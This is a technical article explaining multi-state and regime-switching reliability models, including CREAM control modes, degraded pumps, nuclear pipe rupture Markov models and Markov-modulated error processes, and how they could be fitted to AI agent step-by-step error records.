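# Multi-state and regime-switching reliability models, and how they could be fitted to AI agent trajectories

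## What does it mean to fail at different rates in different modes?

Reliability engineering estimates how often and how soon machines, programs and the people who run them fail. Its simplest models give each component one failure rate, but the rate often depends on the component's condition. A tired operator makes more errors than a rested one, and a pump with a worn bearing stops more often than a new pump. Multi-state and regime-switching models let a component pass through several conditions, each with its own performance level or error rate. Engineers and statisticians built these models for equipment, and researchers have since fitted some of them to software, animal behaviour and language models.

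### Basic terms

An *error* is a wrong step within a run, such as when an operator misreads a gauge or an AI agent opens the wrong file. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A *failure* is a "loss of ability to perform as required", as defined in *failure* (2017), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. For an AI agent, failure means an unsuccessful run, such as a coding task that ends with the program still broken. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices, and then opens the right one has made an error without failing.

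A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of steps, observations and outcomes in one run of an AI agent. For a coding agent, it includes every command the agent issued, what the computer returned, and whether the final tests passed. One trajectory can hold several errors, and it isn't always obvious which of them mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs, instead identifies the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. These can be different steps, so anyone counting the steps before an error has to choose a definition first.

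The *hazard* is the chance of a first error or failure in the next step or unit of time, given none so far. If 1,000 runs reach step ten without an error and 20 of them go wrong at that step, the hazard at step ten is 0.02. For continuous time, Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, writes the hazard z(t) as

z(t)Δt = P(t < T < t + Δt | T > t),

where T is the time of the failure and Δt a short interval. The condition after the bar removes every run that has already failed.

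A *state* is one of the finitely many values that a model's variable can take. A pump might have three states: full flow, reduced flow and stopped. A *regime* is a condition that lasts for some time and sets the error rate while it lasts. For example, a worn bearing might make a pump cut out twice a week until someone replaces it. A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. The pump's daily record is a Markov chain if the probability of each state tomorrow depends only on its state today, and not on how many days it has already been in that state.

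### Hollnagel's four control modes

A *mode*, the informal version of a regime, is a way of working that has its own error rate. The idea is familiar in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people err in hazardous work. Erik Hollnagel introduced CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, in 1998, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the techniques analysts use. CREAM has four control modes, which differ in how much control the operator has over what happens next. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) gives an interval of failure probability for each mode.

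| Control mode | How the operator chooses the next action | Probability that an action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | By planned procedure, with some improvisation | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | By habit or by surface features of the situation | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Unpredictably or haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 |

The lowest figure varies between publications. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), on the reading of radiographs in the French nuclear sector, gives it as 0.00005, ten times higher. So does the table in *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021). But Wu and colleagues later use a formula that starts the strategic mode at a base-ten logarithm of −5.3, which is 0.000005, so the larger number looks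 like a misprint that dropped a zero.

The intervals overlap a great deal. Strategic and tactical control share the range from 0.001 to 0.01, tactical and opportunistic share 0.01 to 0.1, and opportunistic and scrambled share 0.1 to 0.5. Every error rate in the tactical or opportunistic interval therefore also falls in another mode's interval. An operator who errs once in 200 actions could be in strategic or tactical control, and only a rate below 0.001 or above 0.5 identifies the mode by itself.

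With CREAM, however, the analyst can find the mode without working backwards from error rates. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine working conditions, including training, available time and time of day, and counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it. The two counts determine the mode. For instance, if five conditions reduce reliability and three improve it, the mode is opportunistic. The task itself doesn't directly affect the result, so two quite different jobs under the same conditions get the same mode and the same interval.

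Hollnagel offered CREAM's probability intervals for each mode as plausible, not definitive, and Bedford and Bayley found that they fit poorly with the rest of the method. CREAM also has an extended version, which starts from a nominal probability for each of 13 types of failure and scales it up or down according to the conditions. Bedford and Bayley ran both versions over all 31,104 combinations of conditions. On average, almost 70% of the extended version's probabilities fell inside the interval for the corresponding mode, but all 13 did so in fewer than 1% of the combinations. The intervals are therefore too narrow to contain the method's own detailed figures, even though they are already too wide to tell neighbouring modes apart. They illustrate how failure rates can differ between modes, but they can't replace measured error rates.

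### The average over modes

Given an error rate for each mode, the overall rate is a weighted average:

average error rate = sum over modes of (share of time in the mode) × (error rate in the mode).

Take an agent with two regimes. In its normal regime it makes an error with probability 0.002 per step, and in its degraded regime with probability 0.05. At each step it moves from normal to degraded with probability 0.01, and from degraded back to normal with probability 0.04. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, which happens when the agent spends 80% of its steps in the normal regime and 20% in the degraded one (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.2 × 0.04). The average is then

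0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0016 + 0.0100 = 0.0116 errors per step.

The degraded regime accounts for a fifth of the steps and about 86% of the errors. Halving the error rate in the normal regime would lower the overall error rate by only 7%, while halving the time spent in the degraded regime would lower it by 41%.

CREAM's intervals give a much less precise average. For an operator who spends 80% of a shift in tactical control and 20% in opportunistic control, the average could lie anywhere from 0.0028 to 0.18, depending on where the true value falls within each interval.

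The weights can also express the analyst's doubt about which mode a person is in, instead of the share of time spent in each mode. *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM* (Kim, Seong and Hollnagel, 2006) replaced the single assigned mode with a probability for each mode. Wu and colleagues did the same for steelworkers. For a worker who transports molten iron, they estimated probabilities of 8.9% for strategic, 90.5% for tactical and 0.6% for opportunistic control, and an error probability of 0.0043. A second worker who divided each shift among the three modes in those proportions would get the same weights, even though the second worker changes mode regularly and the first may never change.

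Software testers use the same weighted average, with kinds of input in place of modes. An *operational profile* lists how often each kind of task or condition occurs in use; for a cash machine it might be 80% withdrawals and 20% balance enquiries. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, advise testers to choose test cases in proportion to the profile. If testers do this strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field.

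Researchers now apply the method to language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the demands on a system of agents into classes of similar difficulty and estimates each class's share from a usage log. These shares can greatly affect overall reliability. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 0.91 on one set of reading questions and 0.55 on another. Its simple weighted average would be 0.87 if nine in ten questions came from the easier set and 0.59 if one in ten did. The accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 differed less between the two sets, so its reliability depended less on the mix.

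A profile of regimes needs the same care. Suppose the two-regime agent spent only 5% of its steps in the degraded regime during testing, perhaps because the test tasks were short. Testers would measure 0.0044 errors per step, but users would see 0.0116, more than two and a half times as many, even though the agent's error rate in each regime had not changed.

### What the average leaves out

The weighted average doesn't show how long a mode lasts, what makes the component switch modes, or whether anyone can observe the current mode.

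Two agents can have the same average error rate but stay degraded for different lengths of time. The two-regime agent stays degraded for 25 steps on average (1 divided by 0.04) and normal for 100. If both switching probabilities were ten times smaller, it would still spend a fifth of its steps degraded and make an average of 0.0116 errors per step, but a degraded spell would last 250 steps on average. Over runs of 50 steps, the agent that switches less often would have many runs almost free of errors and some that were bad from start to finish. The two agents would therefore have different chances of finishing a run without an error.

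*Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of how people move between modes. In the study, 24 teams of four each ran a simulated gas network for about an hour, and a researcher then used videotapes to assign each minute to one of Hollnagel's four modes. The teams changed mode 280 times in total, or roughly once every five minutes per team, and only five of those changes skipped a neighbouring mode. Teams left opportunistic control 121 times, 77 times for tactical control and 44 times for scrambled control. A Markov chain can be fitted to counts like these, together with the time spent in each mode. Basic CREAM has no such counts because it only assigns one mode to each set of conditions.

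Teams in a shared room spent less time in scrambled control than teams whose members sat apart and used a three-dimensional display. Hollnagel explains changes of mode by how much time operators believe they have. In his account, a wrong action in scrambled control uses up time and adds to the panic, while a right one brings the goal closer and restores some control. If he is right, an error can prolong the mode that produced it. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because Stanton and colleagues measured time in each mode and changes of mode, but not error rates by mode.

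It is less clear whether anyone can observe the mode. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes had a rank correlation of 0.793, which gave Stanton and colleagues a high degree of confidence in the categories. This is weaker evidence than 79% agreement would be, because a rank correlation only measures whether two coders put the minutes in a similar order. One coder could rate nearly every minute slightly worse than the other did, and the correlation could still be high. Both coders also worked from recordings, whereas a supervisor who wants to step in needs to know the mode while it lasts. The modes in an operational profile are usually easier to observe, since a log can show whether a customer asked for cash or for a balance, but a log of an AI agent's steps has no such label for a degraded regime.

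Three families of models fill these gaps. In multi-state system models, the states are levels of performance, such as a pump at full flow, at half flow or stopped, and the system fails when its performance drops below what users demand. In models with a *Markov-modulated failure rate*, a Markov process moves the component between regimes, and the current regime sets the failure or error rate. In a *hidden Markov model*, the analyst cannot observe the regime directly and has to infer it from errors and other signs in the record.

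## How do engineers model a component that is degraded but not failed?

In traditional reliability theory, a component is either working or failed. A pump running at half flow fits neither state, so an analyst overstates the risk by counting it as failed and understates the risk by counting it as working.

In a multi-state model, each state has a *performance level*, which is a number such as 100, 50 or 0 litres per second. The *demand* is the performance that users need. A *structure function* is the rule that turns the performance levels of the components into the performance level of the system. Reliability is then the probability that performance meets demand:

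reliability = P(system performance ≥ demand).

In *A combined method for reliability analysis of multi-state system of minor-repairable components*, Qin, Niu and Li (2016) call the probability that a system meets demand at a given moment its *availability*, because the components they study can be repaired. A repairable system that meets demand today may have fallen short last week. Without repairs, and with constant demand, performance cannot improve, so a system that meets demand at hour 2,000 has met it since the start. Availability then equals reliability, the probability that the system has met demand throughout.

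### From two states to many

*Multi-state system reliability* (Liu, Xiahou and colleagues, 2024) traces the field of multi-state reliability back to *Cannibalization in multicomponent systems and the theory of reliability* (Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, 1968), which studied how a crew should move working parts around inside a machine to keep it going. In the 1968 paper, each part either worked or didn't, but the machine could run at several levels. *Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization* (Hochberg, 1973) then allowed the parts to have several levels too.

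In the late 1970s mathematicians asked which structure functions make sense. Barlow and Wu's *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978) uses minimal paths, which are sets of just enough components to keep the system running. Each path has the state of its worst component, and the system has the state of its best path. If two pumps work side by side, each is a path on its own, so the system takes the state of the better pump.

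*Multistate coherent systems* (El-Neweihi, Proschan and Sethuraman, 1978) proposes a broader class of systems that meet three conditions: improving a component never makes the system worse, every component matters at every level, and if all components are at the same level, so is the system. Under these conditions, a system can't outperform its best component. *Multistate Reliability Models* (El-Neweihi and Proschan, 1978) compares this class with the alternatives.

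That excludes the common case in which component outputs add up. Two pumps at half flow, for example, can together deliver full flow, which is more than either delivers alone. A third definition in the same survey, by Sheldon Ross, allows this because it only requires that the system never gets worse when a component improves.

Lisnianski and Levitin published the first book on multi-state reliability in 2003. Engineers have since used multi-state models for power systems, factories, computer networks and spacecraft, according to Liu and colleagues.

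### One pump with three states

Suppose a pump starts at full capacity and nobody repairs it. Its transition rates per 1,000 hours are 0.1 from full capacity to degraded, 0.01 from full capacity to failed, and 0.5 from degraded to failed. The rate of 0.1 means that a pump at full capacity has a probability of about 0.1 × Δt of becoming degraded over a short interval of Δt thousand hours.

The *Kolmogorov equations* track how probability flows into and out of each state. With t in thousands of hours, they are

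dp_full/dt = −(0.1 + 0.01) p_full

dp_degraded/dt = 0.1 p_full − 0.5 p_degraded

dp_failed/dt = 0.01 p_full + 0.5 p_degraded.

The first equation has the solution p_full = e^(−0.11t). Putting this into the second gives

p_degraded = (0.1 / 0.39) × (e^(−0.11t) − e^(−0.5t)),

where 0.39 is the difference between 0.5 and 0.11. The probability of the failed state is whatever remains. At 2,000 hours, t is 2, and the three probabilities are 0.8025, 0.1114 and 0.0860, or about 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09.

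The pump's hazard rises over time even though all three rates are constant. A new pump fails at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. By hour 2,000, about 12% of the surviving pumps are degraded, and the hazard among survivors is 0.88 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 0.07 per 1,000 hours. An engineer who recorded only whether each pump was running would see this sevenfold rise and might not guess that it came from a mixture of two constant failure rates.

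### Two pumps side by side

The *universal generating function*, which Igor Ushakov introduced in the 1980s, combines components without listing every joint state by hand. It writes each component as a polynomial whose coefficients are probabilities and whose exponents are performance levels. For the pump at 2,000 hours it is

u(z) = 0.8025 z^100 + 0.1114 z^50 + 0.0860 z^0.

The letter z has no physical meaning. It only keeps each probability next to its performance level.

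To combine two pumps, the analyst pairs every term of one polynomial with every term of the other. The probabilities multiply, provided that the pumps are independent, and the structure function combines the exponents. For pumps in parallel the exponents add. For pumps in series, where the water passes through both, the smaller exponent applies because the weaker pump is the bottleneck. The analyst then collects terms with equal exponents. In parallel, this gives

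U(z) = 0.6440 z^200 + 0.1789 z^150 + 0.1505 z^100 + 0.0192 z^50 + 0.0074 z^0.

The coefficient of z^100 is the probability that one pump is at full capacity and the other has failed (0.1381), plus the probability that both are degraded (0.0124). If the demand is 100, the reliability is the sum of the first three coefficients, 0.973. A two-state model gives a different answer, which depends on whether it counts a degraded pump as working or failed.

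| How the analyst counts a degraded pump | Reliability | Probability of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| At half capacity | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| As failed | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| As fully working | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Although the reliabilities look similar, counting degraded pumps as failed overstates the probability of falling short by almost half, and counting them as fully working understates it by a factor of 3.6. Barlow and Wu's rule would also give 0.961 here, because it would classify a system with two degraded pumps as degraded.

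The same polynomial gives the average shortfall. Users demand 100, and the system falls 50 short with probability 0.0192 and 100 short with probability 0.0074, so the average shortfall is 1.7.

Results like these can be very sensitive to the demand. Qin and colleagues analysed part of a power station's coal supply, in which four feeders load two conveyors. After half a year, the probability that the system could carry at least 200 tons a day was 0.898. Most of the remaining probability was at exactly 190 tons, the output when one conveyor is at full capacity and the other is partly degraded. If the boiler needed only 190 tons a day, the probability of meeting demand would be 0.988.

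The polynomial also assumes that the pumps' states are independent. If the two pumps drew from the same dirty tank and were always in the same state, they would meet a demand of 100 with probability 0.914, so the chance of falling short would be three times what the polynomial gives.

### Estimating the rates

If a meter shows the state, the rates of moving between states are easy to estimate. *Reliability Analysis of Multi-State Engine Units Utilizing Time-Domain Response Data* (Fang, Tao and Tee, 2016) divides the output of a 288-kilowatt engine into four levels and estimates each rate by counting the moves from one level to another and dividing by the hours spent at the starting level. The engine fell from full power to the next level, 241 kilowatts, 28 times in 40,711 hours at full power, a rate of 0.0007 per hour. It returned to full power 37 times in 104 hours at 241 kilowatts, a rate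 of 0.36 per hour. Some of the other rates depend on very few events. The engine went from 123 kilowatts to a complete stop only once, so that rate is very uncertain even with nearly five years of records.

Nuclear pipes are a harder case, because they almost never rupture. *Use of Markov Piping Reliability Models to Evaluate Time Dependent Frequencies* (Fleming and Lydell, 2004) describes a model with four states: sound, flawed, leaking and ruptured. A flaw is a crack or thinned wall that an inspector could detect. It can grow into a leak or lead directly to a rupture, and repair returns a flawed or leaking pipe to the sound state. *Reliability Analysis of Nuclear Piping System using Semi-Markov Process Model* (Veeramany and Pandey, 2010) lists a set of rates from Fleming's earlier work.

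| Transition | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Sound to flawed | 0.000435 |
| Flawed to sound, by repair | 0.021 |
| Flawed to leaking | 0.000179 |
| Flawed to ruptured | 0.00000953 |
| Leaking to sound, by repair | 0.792 |
| Leaking to ruptured | 0.0197 |

At these rates, repair comes first for about 99% of flaws and 98% of leaks, and about one flaw in 1,500 ends in a rupture. But a flaw lasts 47 years on average before it is repaired or gets worse, so flaws accumulate over the life of a plant.

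The rupture hazard therefore rises with age, as it did for the pump. It starts at zero, since a sound pipe has to develop a flaw before it can rupture. With the rates above, it is about three times as high in year 40 as in year 10, and by year 60 it has reached just under three quarters of its final value. Risk assessments commonly assume a constant rupture frequency, which Fleming and Lydell argue underestimates the risk in the second half of a plant's life.

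The repair rates come from the inspection schedule. For flaws, the formula is

repair rate = (chance of inspection × chance of detection) / (time between inspections + time to repair).

For example, a pipe with a one-in-four chance of inspection every ten years, by inspectors who find 90% of flaws, has a repair rate of about 0.023 per year. If inspectors always return to the same quarter of the welds, the average rate across all welds stays the same, but the rate for the other three quarters is zero. Engineers can use the formula to estimate how much a better inspection programme would reduce ruptures.

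*Initiating Event Frequencies for Internal Flooding and High-Energy Line Break PRAs* (Fleming, Lydell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that the model was "sound and appropriate as a first-order model of pipe rupture". Engineers later applied it at 27 plants, according to *Traditional Markovian Modeling vs. Cumulative Damage Modeling* (Youngblood and Fleming, 2026). Fleming and colleagues now mainly use it for comparisons. They divide the hazard under a proposed inspection programme by the hazard under the usual one, then multiply a frequency from service data by that ratio. This is a cautious use of the model, because an error that inflated every rupture rate by the same factor would mostly cancel out.

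Engineers can also derive the transition rates from physics when service records are scarce. *Multi-State Physics Models of Aging Passive Components in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* does this for corrosion cracking in welds.

### Sojourn times that are not exponential

In a Markov model with constant transition rates, a component's chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has already been there. The time it spends in a state, called the *sojourn time*, therefore has an exponential distribution. This is often implausible for wear, since a bearing that has been grinding for a month is probably closer to seizing than one that started yesterday.

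A *semi-Markov model* allows any distribution of sojourn times. The next move can depend on the present state and the time since the component entered it, but not on anything earlier. Suppose the pump's degraded state always lasted exactly 2,000 hours, instead of 2,000 hours on average. No pump could have passed through it and failed by hour 2,000, so the only failures would be direct ones. The probability of being in the failed state at that hour would be 0.018 instead of 0.086.

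To calculate the state probabilities, Veeramany and Pandey start with the density of leaving state i for state j at time t:

c_ij(t) = f_ij(t) × product over k ≠ j of [1 − F_ik(t)].

Here f_ij is the density of the time until that move would happen if it had no competitors, and each bracket is the probability that a competing move to state k has not happened yet. The probability of being in state j at time t, having started in state i, then follows from the first move:

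P_ij(t) = (probability of no move by t, if i = j) + sum over k of ∫ c_ik(s) P_kj(t − s) ds,

with the integral running from 0 to t. The component either hasn't moved, or it moved to some state k at time s and had the remaining time to get from k to j. These equations rarely have a neat solution, so Veeramany and Pandey solved them numerically.

They applied the method to the time before a pipe develops its first flaw, which they modeled with a Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall with age. They kept the mean at about 2,300 years and varied the spread. Ruptures were rarer than in the Markov model when the standard deviation was 0.6 times the mean, and more common when it was 1.3 times the mean.

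This is because a plant runs for only the first few decades of those 2,300 years. The chance of a flaw within 60 years is 2.6% in the Markov model, about 0.2% with the narrow distribution and about 6% with the wide one. Ageing here means a flaw rate that rises with time, which only the narrow distribution has. The wide one has a falling rate, so the higher rupture hazards are not an effect of ageing. All of the results depend on a mean that no plant has run long enough to check.

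Using service data, Fleming and colleagues found that failure rates rose with age in every group of water pipes they analysed, and their adjustments for age were mostly between two and four. The rise alone doesn't favour a semi-Markov model, since flaws that accumulate at constant rates can also make failures more frequent.

Timing matters for repair too. Youngblood and Fleming simulated a component that failed once its accumulated damage crossed a threshold. With about 80 inspections at random times, nearly 10% of the components failed. When inspectors came only after estimated damage had reached a warning level, about 1% failed, with far fewer inspections. The second result is a best case, because the simulated inspectors had almost perfect knowledge of the damage. Still, a Markov repair rate couldn't have represented the difference, since it only includes the average frequency of inspection.

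### The growth of the state space

The number of joint states in a system grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten pumps with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have almost 3.5 billion, so writing a Kolmogorov equation for every combination soon becomes impossible.

If the components are independent, engineers usually solve each one separately and combine the results with the generating function. For a network of three pipes, Qin and colleagues replaced 12 joint equations with three separate sets of two, two and three equations. In their example with four feeders and two conveyors, the components have 2,304 combinations of states (they print 6,912, apparently by mistake), but only six levels of output remained after they merged equal outputs and dropped the least likely ones.

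The generating function describes performance at one moment, such as hour 2,000. Liu and colleagues mention an extension for performance that changes over time, the Lz-transform, and others for components that affect each other. When a system is too large or complex for any of these methods, engineers simulate many random histories and count how often performance falls below the required level.

Another remedy is to merge states that users can't tell apart. In *A Markov model of a complex technical system*, Malinowski (2015) considers a small power network with eight components, each either working or failed, which gives 256 combinations. A customer notices only three conditions: normal supply, emergency supply and no supply. Malinowski derives the transition rates between these three and treats the result as a Markov process. This is an approximation, because combinations merged into the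 same state can differ in ways that affect what happens next. For example, a network that has just recovered from a blackout probably has fewer working components than one that has run normally for a year, and is therefore probably closer to its next failure.

### Errors within a state

In all of these models, a component changes state at random times, and its state then fixes its performance. A degraded pump, for example, delivers 50 litres per second until it fails. The two-regime agent differs because its regime fixes only the probability that a step is right, which is 95% even in the degraded regime.

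An analyst could treat the share of correct steps as the agent's performance level. This would be 0.998 in the normal regime and 0.95 in the degraded one. If the demand were 0.99, the agent would meet it 80% of the time, but this wouldn't give the chance that a run contains an error. A 50-step run has about a 10% chance of at least one error if it stays in the normal regime throughout, and about a 92% chance if it stays in the degraded one.

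The piping model comes closer to describing an agent, because a flaw raises the rate of rupture. However, a rupture is itself a change of state, and it ends the process. An agent can open the wrong file, remain in the same regime, and make another error on the next step. Describing such errors requires a second random process whose rate depends on the current state.

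## What happens when a Markov process sets the failure rate?

The simplest model of repeated errors is a *Poisson process*, in which events happen one at a time at a constant rate and past events don't affect future ones. If a machine stops at a rate of 0.1 per hour, its chance of stopping in the next minute is about 0.0017, whether it last stopped a minute ago or a month ago. In a *doubly stochastic* Poisson process, the rate itself also varies at random. Past events then help predict future ones, because the rate is more likely to be high after a cluster of recent stops. When a Markov chain sets the rate, the process is a *Markov-modulated Poisson process*.

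### From looms to random environments

David Cox introduced statisticians to doubly stochastic processes in 1955. One of his examples was a loom that stops whenever the weft, the crosswise thread, breaks. He suggested a breakage rate that stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value. Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *What happened to discrete chaos, the Quenouille process*, found earlier examples, including a rainfall model from 1947. Many statisticians still call these processes Cox processes.

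In 1963 Donald Gaver applied a similar idea to reliability by treating a device's hazard as a random function of time. According to Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir, this led to the modern concept of a conditional intensity, the rate of events given everything that has happened so far.

*Reliability of Complex Devices in Random Environments* (Çinlar and Özekici, 1987) studies devices whose components all work under the same changing conditions. A heatwave, for example, might wear out several components at once, so their lifetimes are not independent. In their model, each component has an *intrinsic age*, which can advance faster in harsh conditions than in mild ones. They proposed collecting the necessary data in the laboratory, under controlled conditions, and then calculating what happens when conditions vary at random.

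Singpurwalla (1995) reviewed models of this kind in *Survival in Dynamic Environments* and pointed out that many of the failure models then in use were special cases that assumed a fixed environment. Singpurwalla also suggested that engineers testing how long a product lasts should record the conditions during the test as well as the failures.

*Bayesian analysis of doubly stochastic Markov processes in reliability* (2021) adds a second Markov process to a multi-state model. This process changes the rates at which the component moves between states, so a pump could wear out faster while its water supply is dirty.

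### The chance of no failure

Two matrices define a Markov-modulated Poisson process. The switching matrix Q contains the rates of moving between regimes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate of moving from regime i to regime j, and the diagonal entries are negative so that each row adds up to zero. The rate matrix L has the failure rate of each regime on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the two-regime agent worked in continuous time, with one step per unit of time, the matrices would be

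Q = [−0.01, 0.01; 0.04, −0.04]

L = [0.002, 0; 0, 0.05],

where a semicolon starts a new row.

To find the chance of no failure, let x_j(t) be the probability that the component is in regime j at time t and has not failed yet. During a short interval Δt the component can fail, leave regime j, or arrive there from another regime. Therefore

x_j(t + Δt) = x_j(t) × (1 − L_jj Δt) + sum over i of x_i(t) Q_ij Δt.

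The sum includes i = j, where the negative diagonal entry of Q accounts for departures. Subtracting x_j(t), dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink gives

dx/dt = x(Q − L),

where x is the row of all these probabilities. The solution is x(t) = x(0) exp((Q − L)t), and adding up its entries gives the probability of no failure by time t:

P(no failure by t) = x(0) exp((Q − L)t) **1**.

Here x(0) is the starting distribution over regimes, and **1** is a column of ones, so multiplying by it sums over the regimes. The exponential of a matrix A is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, just as for an ordinary number. *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes* (Mandjes and Spreij, 2016) derives the same formula with the matrices transposed. In that paper, the component is a company that may default on its debts, and the regime is the state of the economy.

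The three-state pump also fits this formula if we leave its failed state out of Q. Its rate of wear (0.1 per 1,000 hours) goes into Q, and its two failure rates (0.01 and 0.5) go into L. The formula gives the same 0.914 chance of surviving 2,000 hours as the Kolmogorov equations did.

The formula also gives the long-run hazard. *Identifying Markov chain models from time-to-event data* (2023) expresses the distribution of the time to reach a final state as a sum of exponentials, one for each eigenvalue of the matrix. Each eigenvalue determines how quickly its exponential dies away. Eventually only the slowest one matters, and the hazard becomes constant. For the pump, the eigenvalues are −0.11 and −0.5, so its hazard levels off at 0.11 per 1,000 hours, eleven times the hazard of a new pump.

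### The two-regime example, step by step

An AI agent works in separate steps, so a model in discrete time suits it better. Özekici (1997), in *Markov modulated Bernoulli process*, replaced the Poisson process with a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails with a probability that depends on the current regime. Özekici and Soyer (2003), in *Bayesian analysis of Markov Modulated Bernoulli Processes*, mention applying the model to power systems in changing weather and to products whose designs change over time.

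In the version described by Kim (2024), in *Analyzing the Duration of Success and Failure in Markov-Modulated Bernoulli Processes*, the regime is constant during a step and can only change between steps. The two-regime agent then needs a matrix V of switching probabilities and a diagonal matrix G of the chances that a step is free of errors:

V = [0.99, 0.01; 0.04, 0.96]

G = [0.998, 0; 0, 0.95].

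The chance of n steps without an error is

P(no error in n steps) = x(0) (GV)^n **1**.

Multiplying by G removes the runs that make an error at the current step, and multiplying by V moves the remaining runs between regimes.

Of 10,000 runs that start in the long-run mix, 8,000 are normal and 2,000 are degraded. At the first step, 16 normal runs and 100 degraded runs make an error, which leaves 7,984 normal and 1,900 degraded runs without one. About 80 of these normal runs then become degraded, and 76 of the degraded runs recover. The second step begins with about 7,980 normal runs and 1,904 degraded ones, and another 111 runs make their first error. After 100 steps, about 4,570 runs still have no errors.

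Using the eigenvalues of GV, the calculation takes one line:

P(no error in n steps) = 0.9494 × 0.99272^n + 0.0506 × 0.90730^n.

For n = 100 this is 0.457. If errors were independent, with the same average rate of 0.0116 per step, the chance would be 0.9884^100 = 0.311. If each run stayed in its first regime throughout, it would be 0.8 × 0.998^100 + 0.2 × 0.95^100 = 0.656.

All three agents average 1.16 errors per 100 steps, but the errors are spread differently across runs. Runs with at least one error contain an average of 1.7 errors if errors are independent, and 2.1 for the two-regime agent. Since the average over all runs is the same, fewer of the two-regime agent's runs contain any errors.

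In continuous time, this always happens when the starting mix is the long-run one. Let A be the hazard that a run accumulates, which corresponds to Çinlar and Özekici's intrinsic age. The chance of survival is the average of e^(−A) over the regime's possible paths. Because the curve e^(−A) bends upwards, this average is at least as large as the curve's value at the average A. For example, if half of all runs accumulate a hazard of 0.2 and half accumulate 2, their chance of survival is (0.819 + 0.135)/2 = 0.477, compared with 0.333 for a run with the average hazard of 1.1.

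An analyst who knows only the average failure rate and assumes it is constant will therefore underestimate the chance of a clean run. This result may not hold if runs don't start in the long-run mix of states. An agent that starts degraded has only a 0.241 chance of 100 clean steps, less than the 0.311 for independent errors, while one that starts normal has a 0.511 chance.

### Why the hazard can rise or fall

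The starting regime also affects how the hazard of the first error changes during a run.

| Step | Hazard if runs start in the long-run mix | Hazard if runs start normal | Hazard if runs start degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0116 | 0.0020 | 0.0500 |
| 11 | 0.0091 | 0.0052 | 0.0320 |
| 26 | 0.0078 | 0.0068 | 0.0154 |
| 51 | 0.0073 | 0.0072 | 0.0082 |
| Long-run limit | 0.0073 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |

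If runs start in the long-run mix, 20% are degraded at first. Degraded runs make errors sooner, so they leave the error-free group faster. Their share of that group falls to about 11%, where new switches into the degraded regime offset the losses. The hazard is then 0.89 × 0.002 + 0.11 × 0.05, or about 0.0073. If every run starts normal, the degraded share climbs from zero to the same 11%, and the hazard rises.

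The agent has the same error rates and switching probabilities whether the hazard falls or rises. Someone who saw only the falling hazard might conclude that the agent was learning, while the rising hazard could look like fatigue or a context window filling up. An analyst therefore needs to know how the runs began before interpreting the shape of a hazard curve. Runs that each begin with a fresh agent may well start mostly in the normal regime, but recordings that begin at a random moment in a long session start closer to the long-run mix of regimes.

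The clock can also start at an error. About 86% of the two-regime agent's errors happen in the degraded regime, and the agent usually stays there for the next step, so the chance of another error immediately afterwards is 0.042, or 3.6 times the average rate. The hazard then falls towards 0.0073 as the agent has time to recover. *Stationary Markovian Arrival Processes, Results and Open Problems* (2019) proves that, in a two-regime Markov-modulated Poisson process, the hazard measured from one event to the next never rises. There is a counterexample with four regimes. With enough regimes, a component can tend to pass through a quiet regime before a bad one, so the hazard can rise again after falling.

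The same work proves that, with two regimes, the wait from a random moment to the next event tends to be longer than the wait between two events. The two-regime agent averages 86 steps from one error to the next (1 divided by 0.0116), but 131 steps from a random starting point to its next error. A random starting point is more likely to fall in a long gap between errors than in a short one, because long gaps contain more steps. An engineer who used the average gap to estimate the time to the first error would underestimate it by about a third.

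Analysts can also use the survival formula to fit the model to a record of events. *The functionalities of LaMa*, a guide to software for models with hidden states, gives a likelihood with a factor exp((Q − L)x) for each quiet period of length x, followed by a factor L for the event that ends it. In the guide's simulated data, events arrive in bursts while the chain is in its second state.

### The extra variance of error counts

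When errors come in bursts, the number per run varies more than it would if errors were independent, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. To calculate it for the two-regime agent, we give each step the value 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The number of errors in a run is the sum of these values, and its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs of steps.

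Each separate variance is 0.0116 × 0.9884 = 0.01147. If errors were independent, the covariances would be zero and the total would be the binomial variance, 0.01147 times the number of steps. In the two-regime example, two steps that are k apart have the covariance

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.002)² × 0.95^k = 0.000369 × 0.95^k.

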